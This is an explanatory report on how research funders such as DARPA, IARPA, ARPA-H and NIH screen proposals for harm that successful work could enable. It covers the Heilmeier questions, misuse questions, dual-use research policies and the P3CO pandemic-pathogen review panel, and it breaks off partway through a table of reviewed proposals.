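# How research funders screen proposals for the harm that success could do

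## What screening for harm from success means

Research funders are the government agencies, universities and charitable foundations that pay for scientific and technical work. They judge proposals mostly on whether the work is good, likely to succeed and reasonably priced. A smaller number also ask what harm from success a project could do, meaning damage that follows because the project achieves its aim. For example, a laboratory might learn how a virus could escape a vaccine so that vaccine makers can prepare for it, but someone could use the same knowledge to harm vaccinated people. A screen is any step, before or during funding, at which someone checks a project for this kind of harm.

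### The Heilmeier questions

The best-known list of questions for judging a research program comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who had earlier worked on the first liquid crystal displays, ran the agency in the mid-1970s. No program got money there until the director signed a "DARPA order", and some of his predecessors had given up reading the orders before signing. Heilmeier read every one and sent back comments, as he recalled in an interview, DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007). He and his staff then agreed on a standing set of questions, which they called "the Catechism". The current version, on the agency's page DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, has eight. In paraphrase, except for the fifth:

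1. What is the aim, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. "What are the risks?"
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it is succeeding?

The fifth question has normally been used to ask about the chance that the project fails and the agency gets nothing for its money, though its wording covers any bad outcome. When Heilmeier recited the list in 2007, he asked about the risks and also whether the proposer had "a risk reduction plan". *George H. Heilmeier* (Cheung and Howell, 2017), written for a memorial volume, reproduces an older wording that joins "the risks and the payoffs" in a single question, much as an investor would. Craig Fields, another former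 director, told an interviewer for DARPA that "no one seeks high risk". He said the agency wants high payoffs, and projects with high payoffs are nearly always risky, slow and often expensive.

Only the fourth question assumes success. Heilmeier's own version was more vivid than the printed one. It asked proposers to assume they were "successful beyond your wildest dreams" and then say what difference that would make to national security. A candid proposer could answer with a harm, but the wording encourages proposers to name a benefit, and they can answer all eight questions well without considering who else might use the result.

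People outside the agency did raise that kind of worry in Heilmeier's day. Bella Abzug, a member of Congress, believed from press reports that DARPA was learning to read minds, and she objected because the project might succeed. Heilmeier recalls that DARPA had no such project and could not have achieved mind reading, though it would have liked the ability. His recollection doesn't address her concern about whether DARPA should have that ability.

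Some later officials added questions about harm to the original list. Jason Matheny told The Cipher Brief, in *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, that when he directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, he asked program managers whether they would regret an invention if it leaked. ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health, has since added a question about misuse. Margonelli (2023), writing as editor of the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, called the original list more neutral and described the additions as framed around danger, loss of control and regret.

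### Misuse, accident and wider social effects

Harm from success is damage that would not have happened if the project had failed. A chemist's burn from a hot plate doesn't count, because it could happen whether or not the experiment worked. Harm from success can happen in three ways.

Misuse means deliberately using a research result to hurt people. For example, a hostile group could read the vaccine-escape study and build the resistant virus, even if the original researchers were careful.

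A successful experiment can cause harm by accident. For example, researchers might look for the mutations that would let an animal virus spread between mammals and find them, and a worker might then unknowingly carry the new strain home. If the experiment had failed, there would have been no such strain to escape.

Research can have wider social effects even if nobody steals or leaks it. For example, software that identifies faces in a crowd might be built to find missing children. Even if it works and its buyers use it lawfully, after some years it could leave nobody able to attend a protest anonymously.

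The first two routes have close counterparts in official language. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that defines biosafety as the practices that reduce unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity as protection against theft, misuse and intentional release. The third route is harder to match. The policy also refers to "significant negative societal consequences", but the phrase describes the severity of damage from any cause, including a laboratory leak or a terrorist attack. Such damage could be, for example, a surge of patients that cripples hospitals or a loss of trade in an important farm commodity.

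The same policy extends the idea of success to unintended results. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, so it applies to a team that accidentally produces a more contagious strain while looking for something else. This is sensible because the strain is equally dangerous whether or not anyone wanted it, and because applicants could easily get round a screen that looked only at their stated aims.

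### Checks that ask a different question

Most researchers already go through several reviews. Those for human-subjects research, animal welfare, laboratory safety and fraud cover how people carry out the work, but not what the results will make possible.

In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee usually based at the researcher's own institution, must approve most federally funded studies on people. It weighs the risks to the subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained. Under the Justice Department's text of the federal rule, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The health department's version, which covers research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains the same sentence (Code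 of Federal Regulations, 2020). A board can therefore count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor, but should not count the harm people could later do with it as a risk.

SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that the boards also look for, and seek to minimize, the risks that research poses to people who are not its subjects. The recommendation covers bystanders whom a study itself endangers, but not a stranger whom somebody harms ten years later with the published method.

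Animal-welfare committees check how the animals are treated, and fraud investigators check whether the data are genuine. Laboratory safety review is closest to screening for harm from success, because good containment also keeps a dangerous organism from escaping by accident. But a safety officer typically accepts the choice of organism and checks whether the filters, locks and training are adequate for it. Reviewers screening for harm from success also ask whether anyone should make the organism at all. A study with willing volunteers, well-kept animals, a sealed laboratory and accurate records could still produce instructions for making a weapon.

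DARPA's guide to writing calls for proposals (DARPA, 2023) lists some of these matters separately from the criteria for choosing winners. It puts human-subjects research, animal use and a security review that DARPA formerly called its policy on countering foreign influence under "special considerations".

### Where a funder can act

A funding decision consists of a series of smaller decisions, and a funder can screen for harm at any of them. DARPA is a convenient example because it publishes its procedure.

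Screening starts with program design, before anyone applies. A program manager is the agency official who designs a research program and recommends which proposals to fund. At DARPA, every program begins with answers to the eight Heilmeier questions, according to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*. Agencies modeled on DARPA also have candidates for program manager pitch a program built around these questions, as Matheny explained in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. A dangerous idea is easiest to drop or redirect at this stage, because no outside team has yet spent months on a proposal.

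Next the agency publishes a call for proposals, and reviewers must judge proposals by the criteria printed in it. DARPA's *Soliciting, Evaluating, and Selecting Proposals Under Broad Agency Announcements and Research Announcements* (2024), the agency's internal instruction, sets three as the minimum: scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and realistic cost. None of them mentions harm. A program manager may add other criteria, so harm can be a ground for choosing between proposals, but only if someone decides to include it. Lawyers, security staff and the director of the technical office all review the text before publication, and any of them could suggest adding harm.

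Managers may talk freely with prospective applicants between the call and the deadline, but they may not replace an applicant's ideas with their own, and they must tell all applicants whatever they tell one about the call's goals. Many calls invite an abstract, a short summary sent before a full proposal. DARPA lets each office choose whether to judge abstracts on technical merit alone, on all the published criteria or in some other way. At least one member of the review team reads each abstract, and a manager who advises against a full proposal must give the applicant a reason.

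Each full proposal gets a written evaluation. The program manager recommends which to fund, and a more senior official, normally the director of the technical office, makes the final choice. That official can accept the recommendation, ask the manager for more work, pick different proposals or withdraw funding for the entire program. Some funders involve outside reviewers at this stage. Under the July 2026 policy, applicants for federal life-science funding must first sign a written statement, called an attestation, of whether their proposal falls in a restricted category. An independent panel then reviews the borderline proposals that an agency is considering funding.

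After choosing a project, a funder can still set conditions in the award terms. For projects that pass its panel, the United States Government requires a plan that may include tighter computer security, limits on who can enter the laboratory, controls on transferring the technology, and notice to a journal's publisher before the authors submit a manuscript.

The decision whether to continue funding gives the funder another chance to screen a project, arguably a better-informed one, because by then there are results to look at. Matheny described agencies of the DARPA type as ending funding every year for teams that are not succeeding. That yearly review was designed to catch failure, so a screen for harm from success would have to use it differently, looking hardest at the teams that are doing well. Funders can also stop work between reviews. NIH has paused research that it identified as potentially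 dangerous under earlier notices, and its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* keeps those projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements under the new policy.

Publication is the last stage, and funders have the least control over it. By then several people already have the knowledge, and the funder's own policy usually favors openness. DARPA, for example, declares full support for scientific exchange. The July 2026 policy does little more than suggest that journals consider a stricter review for worrying manuscripts.

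### Reject, reshape, condition

A screen can affect a project in one of three ways. The funder can reject the project by refusing the money, reshape it by changing the work itself, or condition it by funding the work with terms attached. Suppose a proposal aims to find out which mutations help a dangerous virus infect human cells. The funder could reject it, reshape it by paying for the same study on a harmless relative of the virus, or condition it by paying for the study as written if the team keeps the list of mutations out of its published paper.

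Funders often combine reshaping and conditioning. The plans that the July 2026 policy requires, for example, include both changes to the experiments and safeguards around them. The difference still matters in judging whether a screen worked. Reshaping should prevent the dangerous result from ever being produced, but under conditioning it may well be produced, and safety then depends on people keeping to the terms for years.

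Rejections are the easiest effect of screening to count and may be the least common. When the interviewer asked Heilmeier how many projects had survived his questions, he could not remember. He suggested that "a better question" was how many had changed because of the discussion, but he gave no number for that either.

### Why the record is thin

His answer is typical of the evidence. Outsiders can read many rules about screening but very few decisions, partly because of confidentiality. DARPA presumes that abstracts, proposals and review papers are protected information, which nobody may disclose without authorization. Unsuccessful applicants can ask for feedback, but only on their own proposal, and the program manager must not tell them how many proposals came in, how many won or who the reviewers were. Each losing proposal got a written evaluation, but outsiders cannot use these records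 to work out even the rejection rate, let alone the share of rejections that had anything to do with harm.

A funder may also have several reasons for declining a proposal. A DARPA program manager weighs the published criteria and the reviewers' opinions together with the money available and the balance of the program. A proposal that frightens a reviewer may also be expensive or overlap with another project. If harm is not among the published criteria, an official who is uneasy about a proposal can decline it on cost or relevance, and the file will then contain only that reason. Conversely, people who later learn that an agency turned down a dangerous proposal may credit the screen when the agency declined it because of the budget.

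The hardest cases to find are proposals that were never written. A researcher who expects a refusal, or a year of extra review, may choose another topic, and an applicant whom a program manager discourages at the abstract stage may never submit a full proposal. There is little direct evidence of this. In a Chinese-language report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, describes the July 2026 policy as a move to chill all research connected with infectious disease. That is an informed critic's judgment of a new policy, and it is not based on a count of abandoned projects. Supporters of a screen could call the missing proposals deterrence while critics could call them lost science, and a published list of rejections would not resolve that disagreement.

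### Five approaches and three disputes

Funders have tried five approaches. IARPA, DARPA and ARPA-H screen by questioning their own officials. From 2012 to 2024, US health officials referred risky NIH proposals to special review, in some cases by a panel. Since July 2026, the US government has refused to fund biological research that would produce certain defined outcomes. Stanford University and several European and British funders make applicants examine the consequences of their work. Some philanthropies fund protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, a strategy called differential development. People who study or run these screens disagree about whether screens change decisions at all, whether reviewers can foresee harm from a proposal alone, and how likely refused work is to go ahead with other funding, which is known as replaceability. Both sides of the first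 question cite DEFUSE, a proposal for research on bat coronaviruses that DARPA declined to fund.

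## Asking the agency's own officials: IARPA, DARPA and ARPA-H

People who favor asking program managers at IARPA, DARPA and ARPA-H about the harm a program could do argue first that programs are easier to change early. While a program is still a few pages of text, its author can remove a dangerous goal or add a safeguard in an afternoon. Once the agency has made awards, the same change could mean renegotiating contracts with several laboratories.

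Asking officials also takes little staff time. *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), a National Academies study that DARPA commissioned, estimated that checking every proposal for ethical and social problems would rarely, if ever, take one employee's full time. And officials can examine secret work that outside reviewers may never see. Jason Matheny, IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018, told Statecraft that every program manager there needs a high-level security clearance.

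An open question also covers more than a list of forbidden experiments, which addresses only the dangers its writers thought of. DARPA starts about 50 programs a year across many technical fields, according to its *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). A manager can ask who might misuse a sensor or a statistical method as easily as who might misuse a virus.

Supporters of the Heilmeier questions don't usually treat them as sufficient. Bob Douglass, a former DARPA program manager, called them a useful first filter. He said that once a defense program had passed it, leaders could go on to consider legal, ethical, safety, privacy and diplomatic issues. The Learning Agency, an education consultancy, reported his comments in *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*, its summary of a discussion among people who had worked at such agencies.

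### Matheny's questions

Matheny's questions start from the assumption that secrecy will fail. Besides the question about regretting an invention that leaked, he told The Cipher Brief, IARPA asked managers whether the technology had intrinsic safeguards that would prevent anyone from using a leaked version against the United States. It also asked whether the technology gave the country an asymmetric advantage, meaning one that rivals could not equally enjoy, and whether any misuse would be catastrophic in itself.

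Two hypothetical examples show how the answers could differ. A receiver that works only with a US-controlled satellite network has an intrinsic safeguard, because it would be useless to a thief. A method for shutting down power grids has no such safeguard, and it might do the most damage to the country that depends most on its grid. If that country is the United States, the method gives it an advantage only until someone else gets a copy.

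Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that someone would steal an advanced classified technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if it stays secret, but theft wipes out that benefit and does damage *L*. With a 10% chance of theft, the program is worth having only if 0.9*B* is greater than 0.1*L*, or *L* is less than nine times *B*. A manager could therefore expect a program to stay secret and still have good reason to drop it. *L* is hard to estimate because nobody has built the technology yet.

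The longer list that Matheny gave Statecraft asks for some of the estimates such a calculation would need:

- How long would a major rival state take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources of al-Qaeda in the 2000s take?
- What advantage would the United States keep after a competitor caught up?
- How could foreign intelligence services misread the program, and how could the agency reduce that risk?
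- Could the agency develop defenses before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
- What design features would make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- What could a red team, a group assigned to attack the plan, find out about these matters, and whose opinion would the manager respect?

A manager can answer the question about regret with a confident "no", but a number of months or a design feature is harder to make up, and another official can check it. The items on defenses and design features also give the manager options short of abandoning the program.

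The list is mainly about enemies, however, and covers wider social effects less well. Matheny counted facial recognition among IARPA's successes because agencies throughout the US government had adopted it. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, he also welcomed Google's purchase of a face recognition tool that IARPA had funded. A manager could consider theft, terrorists and rival states at length without considering how lawful use of such a tool would affect privacy at home. The question about catastrophic misuse might prompt that thought, but a manager asked about "catastrophic" harm could easily overlook a gradual loss of anonymity.

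### Deciding whether to keep a program secret

Before starting any program, IARPA also weighed the advantages and disadvantages of making it secret, a process it called research technology protection. Officials asked where the people who could solve the problem worked. Most academics have no security clearance, so a secret program would exclude them. Officials also asked whether the work needed a mix of academics and contractors, or whether the agency should instead offer a prize open to anyone in the world.

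The results sometimes surprised Matheny. He had thought some problems were much better kept secret, but the analysis showed that secrecy would bring little benefit and that the agency could not solve them in secret. For other problems he found the opposite.

Officials use this analysis to decide who may know about a program, and the question about regret to help decide whether the program should exist. The answers can conflict, for example when a program needs university researchers, which argues for openness, but aims at something the agency would regret sharing. Changing the classification would not solve that problem, so officials would have to redesign the program or give it up.

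Both secret and open programs carry risks. Matheny thought that people who work among guards, guns and computers cut off from outside networks come to trust those protections too much, although they have failed many times. A foreign intelligence service may mistake an open program for work on an offensive weapon and respond by developing one itself.

### What the National Academies recommended to DARPA

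In 2010, DARPA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a way to think through the ethical, legal and societal issues (ELSI) of military research. The study focused on technologies cheap enough for small states, groups or individuals to use, such as cyber weapons and synthetic biology. Its committee assumed that defending the country is morally sound. Because some military technologies are meant to hurt people, the committee was often concerned with unnecessary harm.

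The committee wanted senior leaders to declare publicly that they cared about these issues and to name someone accountable for them. It then recommended five processes:

1. Screen every proposed project, including classified ones. Applicants would say what issues they foresaw, and the agency would make its own assessment.
2. Review the projects that raised concerns, asking how likely and how serious the problems were and whether anyone could reduce them.
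3. Monitor all projects as they proceed, including those that had raised no concern at the start.
4. Consult members of the public where needed.
5. Review the agency's own procedures periodically.

The first step only sorts projects, and the committee expected most to pass without further review. The closer review would reveal false alarms, and monitoring would give the agency a second chance to catch a danger it had missed. If a project did raise concerns, the committee said the agency could go more slowly, modify the work, or pay for a companion study of its effects. The National Academies expected agencies to abandon a project only "in extreme cases".

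The committee also worried that its advice would become a checklist that staff complete without thinking, as often happens to sensible policies in large organizations, so it asked for procedures with "a light footprint" on program managers. It described good judgment by applicants and officials as perhaps the most important protection, and saw the procedures as a way to support that judgment. This fits DARPA's habit of trusting its managers, but it relies heavily on the manager who least wants to look for problems.

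### What DARPA adopted

DARPA's use of advisers is the clearest sign of adoption. Its *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024), the introduction to a podcast episode, describes experts in medicine, science, law and ethics who helped managers and research teams find and reduce problems throughout three programs. One of these, In the Moment, studies how trusted people make decisions in changing situations, so that engineers can measure how closely an algorithm matches them. Another, URSA, an urban reconnaissance program, worked on telling hostile people from harmless ones.

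Safe Genes, the third program, dealt with genome editing, including gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Its researchers looked for ways to control, counter and reverse such changes, so addressing harm was part of the program's technical purpose as well as a subject for its advisers. The publications DARPA lists for Safe Genes include an introduction to gene drives for the general public and a classification of ways to involve local communities. These come closest to the committee's advice on consulting the public.

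There is less evidence that DARPA began screening every project, as the committee wanted. By April 2024, ten years after the study, DARPA had advisers in some programs, but Bart Russell, deputy director of its Defense Sciences Office, was still discussing what it would mean to include these issues more formally across the agency. Rebecca Crootof, DARPA's first ELSI Visiting Scholar, was developing a process for doing so. DARPA's minimum criteria for judging proposals that year were merit, mission and cost. *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed adding numerical forecasts to DARPA's assessments of these risks.

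### ARPA-H's guides of 2023 and 2026

ARPA-H went further than DARPA by including misuse in its version of the Heilmeier questions. According to The Learning Agency, Matheny had added a question at IARPA about how a program might be "misperceived or misused" and how to prevent it, and ARPA-H adopted the same wording. Candidates for program manager answer ARPA-H's questions in their applications, and current managers use them to develop new programs.

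ARPA-H publishes a guide to answering the Heilmeier questions, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions*. The guide had ten questions in October 2023 and eight in August 2026. Much of the text is identical in both versions, so the deletions are easy to see.

| Subject | October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main meaning of "risks" (question 5) | Reasons the program might fail | Reasons the program might fail, answered briefly at first |
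| Management and adoption risks | Included | Included, for candidates who advance |
| Dual use | Could the solution have dual uses without "potential devastating consequences"? Is there a lower-risk alternative? | Removed |
| Reputation | Could people think the government was encroaching on civil rights? | Removed |
| Equitable access | Question 9 | Removed |
| Misperception and misuse | Question 10 | Removed |

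In its tenth question, ARPA-H had asked candidates whether "bad actors" could exploit the results, whether the program would create data that threatened privacy or cybersecurity, and whether the solution had built-in safety mechanisms. It also asked about unintended consequences. In *Preventing the Misuse of Breakthrough Health Research*, the Institute for Progress commended the agency's leaders for introducing this question and the one on access. It was responding to ARPA-H's *Request For Information*, in which the agency sought ideas for an ELSI framework to guide its investments and said it must consider their secondary effects, good and bad.

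The misuse question disappeared some time between July 2025 and August 2026. ARPA-H's *Program Manager Application*, a web page that mentions a presidential order of July 7, 2025, still has all ten questions. Its fifth question is wider than before, covering "any risks the program itself may present" as well as obstacles to success. In the question on access, ARPA-H had already replaced a reference to equitable access with one to reaching everyone. In April 2026 ARPA-H (2026) advertised for managers who see risk as something to "sequence and manage (not avoid)", and the advertisement does not mention misuse.

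ARPA-H gives no reason for the deletions in the new guide. Length may be one, because the program concept in an application shrank from three pages to one, and candidates must now devote 99% of it to the first four questions. That wouldn't explain why dual use is also missing from the risks that candidates address later, when they have more room. The access question was removed at about the same time, which could reflect a wider change in the agency's priorities, though misuse and equity are separate concerns and the agency may have had separate reasons. ARPA-H tells candidates that the guide is not exhaustive and to expect further feedback, so an official can still raise misuse in conversation.

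Adam Russell, a former acting deputy director of ARPA-H, told The Learning Agency that agencies should embrace their freedom to add questions. He also thought that once an agency had a list, it should keep to it in a principled way. The ARPA-H guides show that an agency that can add a question on its own authority can delete it just as easily and quietly.

### Where ARPA-H still covers misuse

ARPA-H continues to address misuse in its calls for proposals, at least in biology. The most detailed example is *BIOGAMI*, a 2026 call for research on proteins that misfold or clump together. Some misfolded proteins, called prions, can pass disease between individuals, and a method for controlling clumping could also reveal how to make it worse.

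The agency limited BIOGAMI to model prions that do not cause disease. It prohibited work that might help prions spread between species, change which hosts or tissues they infect, or allow misfolded proteins to pass between individuals. Every applicant must complete a questionnaire on dangerous gain-of-function research, and the agency may reject a proposal for such research without further review. If a funded team finds conditions that could increase protein clumping, it must stop that line of work immediately and tell the program manager. Teams must also plan their data sharing so that they do not publish methods with malicious uses.

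A second ARPA-H call, for a program called TIGAR, includes two shorter rules. Teams may not spend health department money on dangerous gain-of-function research, and they may buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal framework for screening orders. Both calls cite Executive Order 14292, the order behind the July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research.

For prions, the BIOGAMI rules are more demanding than the old tenth question, because an applicant can't satisfy them with a thoughtful paragraph. They are also much narrower. A program to combine millions of medical records could create serious opportunities for blackmail or surveillance, and in 2023 the guide would have prompted its designer to consider that. The gain-of-function rules would not, because the program doesn't involve a biological agent.

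### Programs that officials dropped or changed

BIOGAMI is a documented case of an agency limiting a program's scope out of concern about harm. The call does not show who decided on the limits. A program manager may have seen the danger unprompted, or the agency's lawyers may have applied the presidential order.

The public evidence from IARPA is weaker. When Matheny described his questions to The Cipher Brief and Statecraft, he named no program that the agency had dropped or redesigned because of the answers. Secrecy could explain this. When an interviewer asked for an example of the agency's forecasting tools in use, he replied that he had no unclassified one, and he would have even less to say about a secret program that officials stopped at the design stage. But outsiders cannot conclude from possible secrecy that the questions changed any program.

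One DARPA project, the Policy Analysis Market, did end over ethics. It was to test whether a futures market, in which people trade on their predictions, could forecast political events. The agency's own officials let it through, but public anger that someone might commit terrorism to profit from the market led to its cancellation. The National Academies' committee cited the case to show that neglecting ethics can deprive an agency of good science, since researchers never fully explored a promising method.

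DARPA's written introduction to the podcast about its advisers does not identify any experiment that the advisers changed or prevented. DARPA did reject DEFUSE, a proposal to its PREEMPT program on animal viruses, but that decision concerned one application and not the design of a program.

### Officials judging their own ideas

The obvious objection is that managers are judging their own ideas. Matheny told Statecraft that the main measure of a manager's performance is whether the agency approves their program. He also said it is awkward for people to look for ways to defeat a technology they are spending a lot of time and money to build. ARPA-H's *What is a Program Manager?* warns managers against becoming "a salesperson for your ideas", but also makes them responsible for advocating for their programs inside and outside the agency. ARPA-H appoints managers for three-year terms, up to six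 years in total, so many will have left before any harm appears.

Program managers don't decide alone. At IARPA, a program goes through several rounds of review, starting with an office director who can stop it, and at ARPA-H it needs the approval of the Director's Office. These reviewers have less personal stake in the idea, but they still choose programs for their potential to transform a field, and they may not look for harm unless it is part of their job. Once proposals arrive, typically no more than two federal staff evaluate each one, according to ARPA-H, and the program manager makes the decision after considering their views.

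At a breakfast event covered by Government Executive, Matheny said that gathering experts in a room is one of the worst ways to choose what to fund, because the loudest or most senior person often prevails. He preferred to have judges rate anonymous proposals, or to average separate scores. An agency could collect opinions about harm the same way, by asking each reviewer for a written estimate before anyone learns what the director thinks.

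Matheny's main remedy was an independent red team. Under his direction, IARPA spent a quarter of its budget on testing and evaluation and reviewed contracts every six months. Agencies like it already pay outside research centers, such as RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, to judge whether a program is working. Those centers have steady funding, so they can risk annoying the government. Matheny thought they were well suited to playing an enemy who has stolen the technology, but the agencies do not usually ask them to. He wanted people who would sincerely try to break the technology and were not friends with the program manager.

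The National Academies' committee suggested a more permanent arrangement, borrowed from industries such as spaceflight, where one mistake can destroy a rocket. Companies in those industries put engineers and quality inspectors on a project team but have them also report to a manager outside it, so that they can raise problems the project's leader has ignored. An agency could do the same with someone responsible for ethical and social issues. The committee said the best arrangement would vary between agencies.

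The conflict of interest matters most when managers must judge whether their own program should exist. They can add a safeguard or narrow a goal and still have a program, which may be a better one, but if they conclude that it should not exist, they give up the work the agency hired them to do. Questions put to managers are therefore more likely to reshape programs than to stop them, and an agency that wants the option of stopping one needs to give that decision to somebody else. There are few alternatives for secret programs, because the committee's other main safeguard is consulting people with different intellectual and political views, which requires telling them what the program is.

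## Referring risky proposals to a panel: NIH from 2012 to 2024

Unlike the agencies that question their own program managers, NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research, had other people review its riskiest proposals. From 2012, its staff selected some proposals on dangerous microbes for extra scrutiny. From 2017, a panel in NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, examined the few that might create a microbe capable of causing a pandemic. The reviewers considered each proposal separately and could support dangerous work if they thought the benefits justified the risk.

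### The case for weighing each proposal

Supporters of case-by-case review argue that some of the most dangerous experiments are also among the most useful. In 2012, Anthony Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute most involved in research on pandemic viruses. In *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Fauci, 2012), he told a Senate committee that identifying an experiment as worrying did not necessarily mean that scientists should avoid it or keep the results quiet. He said that altering a microbe and observing the effects is a standard method that had led to vaccines against influenza, polio and chickenpox and to drugs for hepatitis C.

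His main example was H5N1 bird flu. The World Health Organization had recorded about 600 human cases since 2003, and nearly 60% of those patients died, but the virus did not spread easily from person to person. If scientists knew which mutations would make it spread easily, they could tell health agencies what to watch for, but a terrorist might want the same list. Reviewers who weigh both the danger and the scientific value of such a study have options besides refusing it or funding it without safeguards. They can ask which laboratory will do the work, whether a safer experiment would answer the question and how the team will share its results.

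They can also keep the useful part of a project and remove or restrict the rest. Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, warned in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) that overly restrictive oversight could stigmatize areas of research, discourage new scientists from entering them and harm public health and security.

Supporters of a panel also want reviewers who have no stake in the grant. In 2017 the White House science office advised departments to assign this kind of review to offices that do not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes that advice and how the health department applied it.

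The argument assumes that reviewers can estimate benefits, but experts disagree about them even after the research is finished. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports interviews with eight specialists about research that makes microbes more dangerous to people. Seven said the research had advanced scientific knowledge. Four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and the other four disagreed. Supporters of weighing benefits against risks could reply that this is a reason to look at each project separately, since a blanket judgment would be wrong for some. But a panel will find it hard to reject a project for having small benefits if respected experts believe the benefits are large.

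### The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), agencies had to look for it in both their current projects and new proposals. They asked three questions in order:

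1. Does the project involve any of 15 listed microbes and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax?
2. Is it likely to have any of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat?
3. Could someone directly misapply the results to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale?

A study of how hospital staff catch Ebola, for example, involves a listed agent but would normally have none of the listed effects, so it would need no further review under this policy. Officials could answer the first two questions largely by comparing a proposal with a list, but the third was harder. Patterson acknowledged that it was more of a judgment call than reviews of animal research, human-subjects research or genetic engineering, and that scientists' usual training does not cover how other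 people might misuse their work.

If the answer to all three questions was yes, the agency assessed the risks and benefits and developed a mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The plan could include changing the experiments, tightening security, testing whether existing drugs or vaccines still worked, or deciding how the team would publish. The agency would consider further steps only if such measures were inadequate: asking the researchers to leave details out of their papers, making the work secret, or refusing or ending the funding.

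NIH relied on universities and other institutions for much of this work. NIH (2013) announced that its staff would check every current and future award. If an award might involve DURC, the institution had to send a letter from its biosafety committee or a similar body assessing the research and giving reasons. If the institution concluded that the research was not DURC, NIH did its own analysis and made the final decision. Institutions had to reassess DURC projects at least once a year, and NIH asked to see manuscripts ten business days before researchers submitted them to a journal.

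A second federal policy, issued in September 2014, required a review body at any institution that received federal money for life-science research and worked with one of the 15 agents, even if a private donor was paying for the work with the agent. Researchers identified possible DURC, the institution assessed it and wrote a plan, and the funding agency approved the plan.

The 2012 policy also gave agencies 60 days to report how many projects involved the listed agents and effects, and 90 days to report how many were DURC. The figures went to the president's adviser for homeland security, and the policy did not require agencies to publish them. NIH officials later told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. Many of these would not have had any of the seven effects, so the number of DURC projects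 was probably much smaller.

### The funding pause of 2014

In October 2014 the government went further and stopped funding some experiments. Two NIH-funded studies from 2011 had already caused alarm by making bird flu spread between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

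The pause applied to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. According to GAO, NIH identified 21 projects with such experiments and later exempted some of them, though GAO does not say how many.

A project could lose its disputed experiments without losing its grant. During the pause, money for two bird flu projects went to other research under the same awards, according to *Research Reviews*, a public record of reviews by the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

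Meanwhile the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, studied the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. In 2016 it concluded that only a small subset was risky enough to need more oversight. It recommended that people from several disciplines review research in this subset before any agency decided to fund it.

### How the P3CO panel worked

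The health department set up such a review in 2017 under a framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The framework covered research likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a microbe that was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent, and that had gained at least some of its transmissibility or virulence through enhancement. Microbes found in nature did not count, however dangerous. The framework also exempted disease surveillance and the development and production of vaccines.

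A proposal to NIAID went through five steps:

1. Scientists reviewed its merit, as they would for any NIH grant.
2. If NIAID was considering funding it, a program officer checked whether it might fall under the framework.
3. A NIAID committee decided whether it needed departmental review. The applicants could then accept that review, change or remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal.
4. The department's panel judged the proposal against eight criteria and made a recommendation.
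5. NIAID decided whether to fund the work and on what terms, and reported its decision to the panel and the White House science office.

The panel's recommendation was not binding. Health department officials told GAO that the National Security Council had decided that only the funding agency could award money or set conditions.

The criteria required a favorable balance of risks and benefits, but the microbe also had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, presumably because there is little value in preparing for a pandemic that would never arise naturally. Researchers could not use the proposed method if a safer one would answer the question equally well. The panel also considered whether the laboratory could work safely and respond to an accident, whether the researchers would communicate their results responsibly, and whether the research was ethically justifiable.

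### Four proposals in seven years

The panel reviewed four projects between 2017 and 2024, all from NIH. ASPR publishes the outcomes:

| Referred | Project | Panel's judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funded with conditions |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded with conditions |
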